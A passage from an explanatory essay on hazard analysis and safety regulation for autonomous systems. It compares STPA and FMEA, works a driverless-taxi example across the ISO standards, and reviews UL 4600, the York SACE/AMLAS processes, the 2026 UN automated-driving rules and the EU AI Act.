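STPA doesn't estimate probabilities, so a manager can't use it to decide which of 50 scenarios to deal with first. FMEA does provide a score. In the version that Sulaman and colleagues used, the analyst rates severity, likelihood and detectability from 1 to 5 and multiplies the ratings. But a catastrophic failure with a likelihood of 0.01% can get the same score as a harmless one with a likelihood of 50%.

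Leveson replies that the probabilities are unreliable anyway. She cites two evaluations in which results from probabilistic risk assessment varied by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and says that every accident she has seen had an assessment showing it couldn't happen. The evaluations are strong evidence, but the accidents are weaker evidence because someone who studies accidents rarely sees the systems whose assessments were right. Mylius argues more modestly that expert judgement may be the best available guide when data are scarce and the harm could be severe.

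Once engineers have found a scenario with STPA, they can use simple arithmetic to estimate how often it would occur. Suppose that the robot's link drops once every 20 kilometres and that 2% of its route is on crossings. It would then stop on a crossing once every 1,000 kilometres. A fleet of 100 robots, each covering 30 kilometres a day, would do so about three times a day.

The results also depend on the analyst. Sulaman and colleagues acknowledge that, with any method, two people starting from the same information will often reach different results. Thomas developed his four classes of scenario partly for this reason, after users complained that the last step of STPA felt improvised. He reports that the classes made results more repeatable and often exposed unknown flaws, but took longer to teach. On one real project, specialists supplied causes for a scenario in under 15 minutes. This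 suggests that choosing whom to ask matters most. An analyst who never speaks to the route planners may not learn that the robot uses crossings.

No method can prove that its list of hazards is complete. STPA makes some gaps visible, because an unanswered question leaves an empty cell in the table. But the table has no cells for a controller that is missing from the diagram. For example, if the analysts leave out the cleaning contractor, nobody will ask what happens when the contractor changes the detergent.

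The collision-avoidance study allows a rough estimate of how many hazards both methods missed. FMEA found 19 of the 30 distinct hazards the two methods identified, and STPA found 11 of those 19, or 58%. If STPA also found 58% of all hazards, its total of 22 means there were about 38, so both methods missed about eight. The true number is probably higher, because some hazards are obvious enough for any method to find, which inflates STPA's success rate.

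A computer search can find some interactions that people miss. Adigun, Camilli and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborative AI Needs Stronger Assurances Driven by Risks*, simulated a robot arm working beside a person at a conveyor belt, with a learned vision system to detect the person's hands. A search program varied the conditions to find cases where the robot and the person came too close. It found that raising the belt's speed from 0.1 to 0.5 metres per second led the robot to breach its safety distance. A production manager might speed up the belt without considering the vision system. However, the search also relied on a list made by people, because it could vary only the conditions its designers had included.

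Nobody has shown that using STPA leads to fewer accidents, which is the most serious gap in the evidence. Leveson lists many industries that use it, but gives no accident rates. She also mentions an American defence programme that had used STPA and was protected from the SolarWinds cyberattack, but plenty of organisations that had never used STPA escaped that attack too. Mylius describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects. Fixing these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, but this judgement was made afterwards and concerns service reliability, not injuries.

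STPA's supporters can fairly reply that serious accidents are too rare for a quick comparison, and that FMEA and fault trees have never had to pass such a test either. A more practical test would be to give analysts the design of a system that later had an accident, without telling them about the accident. Leveson and Thomas say this has been done, and that in some cases only STPA found the cause. Their handbook doesn't say how many times this was tried or how often STPA failed. Those two figures would be more informative than a list of industries that have adopted STPA.

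## Standards and laws: who must check the whole system

Any method for finding dangerous interactions, including STPA, depends on someone being responsible for applying it to the whole system. Car engineers divide safety work among several technical standards, which are documents that set out methods agreed by experts. Companies usually follow these standards voluntarily, though regulators and courts may use them to judge good practice. Each standard covers dangers with a different kind of cause, and a driverless car needs all of the standards.

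### Four standards for one car

| Standard | Cause of harm it covers | Edition |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | 2018 |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise although nothing has broken | 2022 |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cyberattacks | 2021 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors in AI components | 2024 |

Under ISO 26262, engineers score each dangerous malfunction for severity (up to 3), for how often the car is in a situation where it would matter (up to 4), and for how hard it would be for the people involved to avoid harm (up to 3). A total of 10 puts the malfunction in the strictest class, D, while totals of 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A. A malfunction that scores 3 for severity and 4 for frequency is in class B if nearly any driver could cope with it, because the third score is then 1. In a car with no driver, the third score will usually be 3, which puts the malfunction in class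 D. Boeing's rating of MCAS similarly depended on how well pilots could cope with a malfunction.

ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, requires engineers to look for conditions, such as glare or an unusual road marking, in which a car with no fault behaves dangerously. ISO/SAE 21434 requires them to work out what an attacker could damage and how feasible the attack is, and to keep watching for new weaknesses after the car is on sale. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety requirements for an AI component, the data used to train and test it, and the argument that its remaining errors are tolerable.

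Suppose a driverless taxi has a camera, a lidar and a radar. One morning the company's security engineers learn of a flaw in the lidar's software that would let an attacker hide real objects. They make every car ignore its lidar until an update is ready that night, because the camera and radar are good enough in ordinary daylight. Late that afternoon, the cars drive west into a low sun. Glare hides a pedestrian from the camera, and the radar is poor at detecting people who are standing still.

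| Standard | What the engineers ask | A likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | What if the lidar breaks? | The car parks within a minute, using the camera and radar |
| ISO 21448 | Can low sun blind a working camera? | Yes, but the lidar still detects pedestrians |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Could an attacker exploit the lidar? | Yes, so the car ignores it until the update |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Did the camera's AI learn from enough pictures with glare? | Yes, and the lidar covers its remaining errors |

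Each answer is reasonable by itself, but two depend on the lidar and a third is to switch it off for the day. Nobody has asked whether a car may drive towards a low sun without using its lidar.

ISO 26262 requires companies to keep safety and security engineers in communication, and a good team might well spot the problem. But this is weaker than requiring them to produce a joint analysis that an assessor can read.

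The combination is also easy to dismiss because it is rare on average, even though a security flaw affects every car at once. Suppose that cars face a low sun for 2% of their driving time, and that a flaw turns off the whole fleet's lidar on one day in 100. A fleet that drives 10,000 hours a day would average two hours a day towards the sun without lidar, but all of that exposure would fall on the day the lidar is off, for a total of 200 hours.

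### One safety case for the whole product

UL 4600, a standard from the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories, instead requires one safety case that covers the whole autonomous product, including its maintenance and the people around it. Koopman was its principal author. It first appeared in 2020, and a third edition followed in 2023. The National Academies committee calls it a good example of a tool for developing safety cases, because every safety claim needs evidence and a chain of reasoning. The standard lists topics that the company must address, without prescribing a particular test or pass mark, and an independent assessor checks the result.

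A small part of the taxi's safety case might look like this.

```
Claim: the car detects pedestrians in time wherever it drives
├── Claim: it does so with every sensor working
│       Evidence: road and track tests, including low sun
├── Claim: it does so after a sensor breaks, until it has parked
│       Evidence: tests with each sensor disconnected
└── Claim: it does so while ignoring a sensor for security reasons
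        Evidence: none yet
```

An assessor would notice that the last claim has no evidence. Somebody still has to think of including that claim, but the writer of a single case has more reason to do so than a specialist working on one of the four standards.

In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) at the University of York describe a more detailed process for building such a case. They divide an autonomous system's work into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. They use one analysis to find errors in the system's picture of the world that could lead to a dangerous decision, as when Cruise's software placed a pedestrian beside the car instead of under it. They use another to find decisions that would be wrong even if that picture were perfect, such as moving out of a school bus's way while its signals are on.

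SACE, the York process for the whole system, has eight phases. Engineers first define where the system will operate, identify hazardous scenarios and decide how it should stay safe in them. They then set requirements and check that the design meets them. In the sixth phase, they work upwards from individual failures, as in FMEA, and include wrong outputs from learned components. In the seventh, they examine what the system does outside its intended conditions, where handing control back to a person may be impractical or unethical. The final phase is testing.

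A companion process, AMLAS, produces a safety case for each learned component. Engineers justify the component's requirements, data, training and tests, then check that the results still hold on the machine's actual hardware. This safety case becomes part of the safety case for the whole system. AMLAS has been used more than SACE. One team applied it to a satellite system that detects wildfires, and another, which included none of AMLAS's developers, applied it to a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians.

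McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't specify precisely how much evidence is enough. They also list cybersecurity and keeping a system safe throughout its life among the issues that still need work. The taxi's pending update involves both, so a company could follow the York process carefully and still overlook the update.

### What a safety case can establish

A good safety case sets out a company's claims, the evidence for them, and the conditions under which they hold. The conditions matter because, as McDermid and colleagues define it, a safety case justifies one application in one operating environment. A case for robotaxis in San Francisco that assumes working traffic lights would give little evidence of how the fleet would behave in a power cut.

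Like any hazard analysis, a safety case can leave out a hazard nobody thought of. The people who write it usually want the product approved, which encourages them to collect evidence in its favour.

A Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although the aircraft had a safety case. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe. Neither the leak nor the hot pipe would have caused the fire alone, so this was also a failure of two systems in combination.

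Reviewers can reduce the problem by trying to refute the safety case, and the company can reduce it by checking the case's claims after the product is in service. UL 4600 requires measurements for these later checks. For instance, the taxi company could count the hours its cars spend facing a low sun with a sensor switched off. If the safety case assumes zero and the count for one afternoon is 200, the company can learn its argument is wrong before anyone gets hurt.

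### Combining safety engineering and machine learning

Building such a case is especially difficult when the evidence comes from both machine-learning researchers and safety engineers. The National Academies committee found that the two groups have different methods, standards and cultures. Machine-learning researchers have concentrated on how well a component performs in isolation, and they generally don't write formal specifications or carry out FMEA. Safety engineers expect components that they can interpret and trace, but making learned components interpretable and traceable is still a research problem.

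The committee puts the best image-recognition program at 97% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of test pictures. That 3% error rate is 30 million times the one-in-a-billion rate commonly required of safety-critical systems. The comparison is rough, because a mistake about one picture isn't the same as a dangerous failure of a car, whose cameras capture the same pedestrian in many successive pictures. The committee's review also stops at the end of 2024.

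The gap is still too large to close with better accuracy alone, so the committee wants engineers to design systems that stay safe when a component makes an error. Backups help, but they help less when their errors share a cause, as with the delivery robot's detectors. Six independent detectors with 3% error rates would all be wrong less than once in a billion (0.03⁶ = 0.0000000007). But if one error in 1,000 had a cause that affected all six, they would all be wrong about 30 times in a million.

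The committee calls for a new engineering discipline that draws on both fields. Some of its proposals would change how engineers work:

- Several teams write the requirements separately and compare them. Close agreement is a sign that the requirements are valid.
- Testers alter the backgrounds of pictures to find out whether a component relies on misleading clues.
- When a system meets something new, engineers collect data on it, retrain the component and adjust the rest of the system to respond properly.
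- An independent body analyses incidents, including near misses, and companies must upgrade the products they have already sold to remove the causes it finds.

The weakness of the first proposal is that programmers who work separately from the same specification often make the same mistakes, so agreement between teams is weaker evidence than it seems. The last proposal would probably help most with failures between disciplines, because an outside investigator isn't bound by a company's division of labour. For example, the NTSB's inquiry into Waymo's school bus incidents disclosed the remote assistant's wrong answer, which a review of the driving software alone would have missed.

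The committee also recommends graduate courses that combine machine learning, computing, system safety, security and cooperation between people and machines. Such courses could teach specialists to recognise when a colleague's decision affects their own work. The committee doesn't cite a trial of such a course, so its effect on safety is unknown.

### United Nations rules on automated driving

Regulators have begun to require a safety case for the whole car. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. Manufacturers must have an audited system for managing safety, show that the car poses no unreasonable risk, monitor it in service and fit a data recorder. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the safety case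 must show that the car is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Regulators also audit the manufacturer's scenarios to check that they cover reasonably foreseeable conditions.

This departs from most vehicle regulation, which relies on fixed tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) quotes a UN session report in which the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests. Fixed tests can't cover every street, but a regulator needs more expertise to judge a safety case than to read a test result.

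The comparison with a human driver also leaves room for dispute. Proposed guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs would let manufacturers choose how to define a competent and careful driver, and would treat no single approach as better. Waymo and Koopman have already reached opposite conclusions about how the company's cars compare with human drivers around school buses.

The rules come in two versions, and their legal force differs:

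| Rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| UN Regulation, for countries such as Japan and the EU's members | Not yet in force. Countries can object until late January 2027 |
| Global Technical Regulation, for countries including the US, China and Canada | Adopted in June, but each country decides whether and how to apply it |
| China's national standard, GB 44721:2026 | Published in July. Applies to new models from July 2027 and all models from July 2028 |

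The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to the binding version of the rules, and more than a fifth of them would have to object to block it. UN News had expected the rules to take effect within about a month. Countries that apply the binding version recognise each other's approvals, so if one authority overlooks an interaction, the system it approves could be accepted in all of them.

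In May, the United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving, according to Inside Global Tech. NHTSA had asked the public in January whether the draft was feasible and compatible with American vehicle standards (*Notice and Request for Comment*, 2026). Meanwhile, states can act on their own, as California did when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

Regulators are still deciding how to handle changes to AI software. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed a UN framework for managing AI in vehicles that would align with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, GlobalAutoRegs reports. It would govern how companies develop and monitor AI, so they wouldn't need a new approval for each model update. Companies could then install urgent fixes quickly, but no regulator would review an update first. A company's own process would have to catch problems like Waymo's school bus failures,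 which began with an ordinary update.

Aviation regulators have moved more cautiously. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued guidance in 2024 for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and proposed more formal provisions in November 2025. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn in use. The first kind is easier to approve because the version in service is the same one engineers tested.

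### When the law is risk-based

In risk-based engineering, engineers estimate how much harm a particular system could do, whereas a risk-based law usually classifies systems by their use and imposes stricter duties on some uses. Two programs that rank job applicants would therefore fall into the same legal class even if one makes ten times as many mistakes.

The EU AI Act bans a few uses of AI, classes others as high-risk and leaves most with few or no duties. The provider of a high-risk system must identify the foreseeable risks, reduce them and judge whether the residual risk is acceptable, throughout the system's life. This process is close to risk-based engineering.

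| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as recruitment and education |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in certain products, such as medical devices and lifts |

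The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, amended the Act and postponed the last two dates. The EU said one reason for the changes was that technical standards were late. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that the extra time doesn't materially reduce the work companies must do.

Most of the Act's high-risk rules don't apply directly to driverless cars. Vehicles and aircraft have their own safety laws, and the European Union's *Recital 49* says the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes rules under those laws. The amendments moved machinery into the same group. Applying both laws to a machine could have created overlaps, according to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, so the Commission must write the AI requirements into the machinery rules instead.

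The amendments also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", one of the main routes into the high-risk class. AI that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer counts, unless its failure or malfunction would endanger someone. That exception clearly covers components that break, but less clearly covers those that do harm while working as designed. For example, an AI feature might shorten waiting times by closing a lift's doors sooner, although the engineers who chose the door sensor had assumed that the doors would close slowly. The feature could then trap a slow walker without malfunctioning in the ordinary sense.

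Another amendment should help with failures between companies. If a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell that company about the system's known limitations and failure modes, and give it access for testing. The duty doesn't apply if the original provider clearly ruled out such a use.

### Duties on developers of the most capable models

The Act treats general-purpose models separately, because their developers can't list every use in advance. All such developers must document their models and give information to companies that build on them, with some exceptions for open-source models. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their developers must:

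- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development and use;
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office;
- protect the model against theft and attack.

The July 2026 amendments did not postpone these duties. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 gives more detail and names four risks to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Comparing a developer's risk report with this shared list can reveal gaps. For example, Anthropic's August 2026 report did not include cyberattacks among its core threats.

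These duties cover more than a test of the model alone, since they include risks from how people use it. But they probably wouldn't have revealed the false murder tip, because the Act defines a serious incident mainly by serious harm, and the tip caused none. The National Academies committee wants an independent body to study near misses of this kind.

### One assessment or several?

Specialist standards have advantages. Only a security expert is likely to find the flaw in the taxi's lidar, and only a camera specialist will know how badly glare affects cameras. A narrow question is also easier to answer and audit. An assessor responsible for the whole car can't master every field and may have to rely on summaries that leave out important conditions, as happened with Boeing's four-second reaction time.

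But specialist assessments don't add up to an assessment of the whole car. In the taxi example, all four could be correct and the car would still be unsafe. A fifth specialist standard would help only if it covered the connections between the others. The case for an integrated assessment is therefore strong, provided it uses the specialists' work and doesn't replace it.

Each team could list what it relies on from the others, and one person with authority to stop the cars could compare the lists before any change. The camera team would list a working lidar, and the security team's change would be to ignore the lidar, so that person might find the conflict in a few minutes. Comparing lists is much less work than testing every combination, and the lists could form part of the safety case that the UN rules require.

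It would work less well for assumptions that nobody knows they are making. Before the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's staff might not have thought to write down that they assumed cars would need help at unrelated moments. An assessor would have needed to ask what happens when every car needs help at once, which requires experience of fleets as well as of cars. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the FIA, the international motoring federation, sensibly describes the UN rules as the beginning of a framework that will need refinement.
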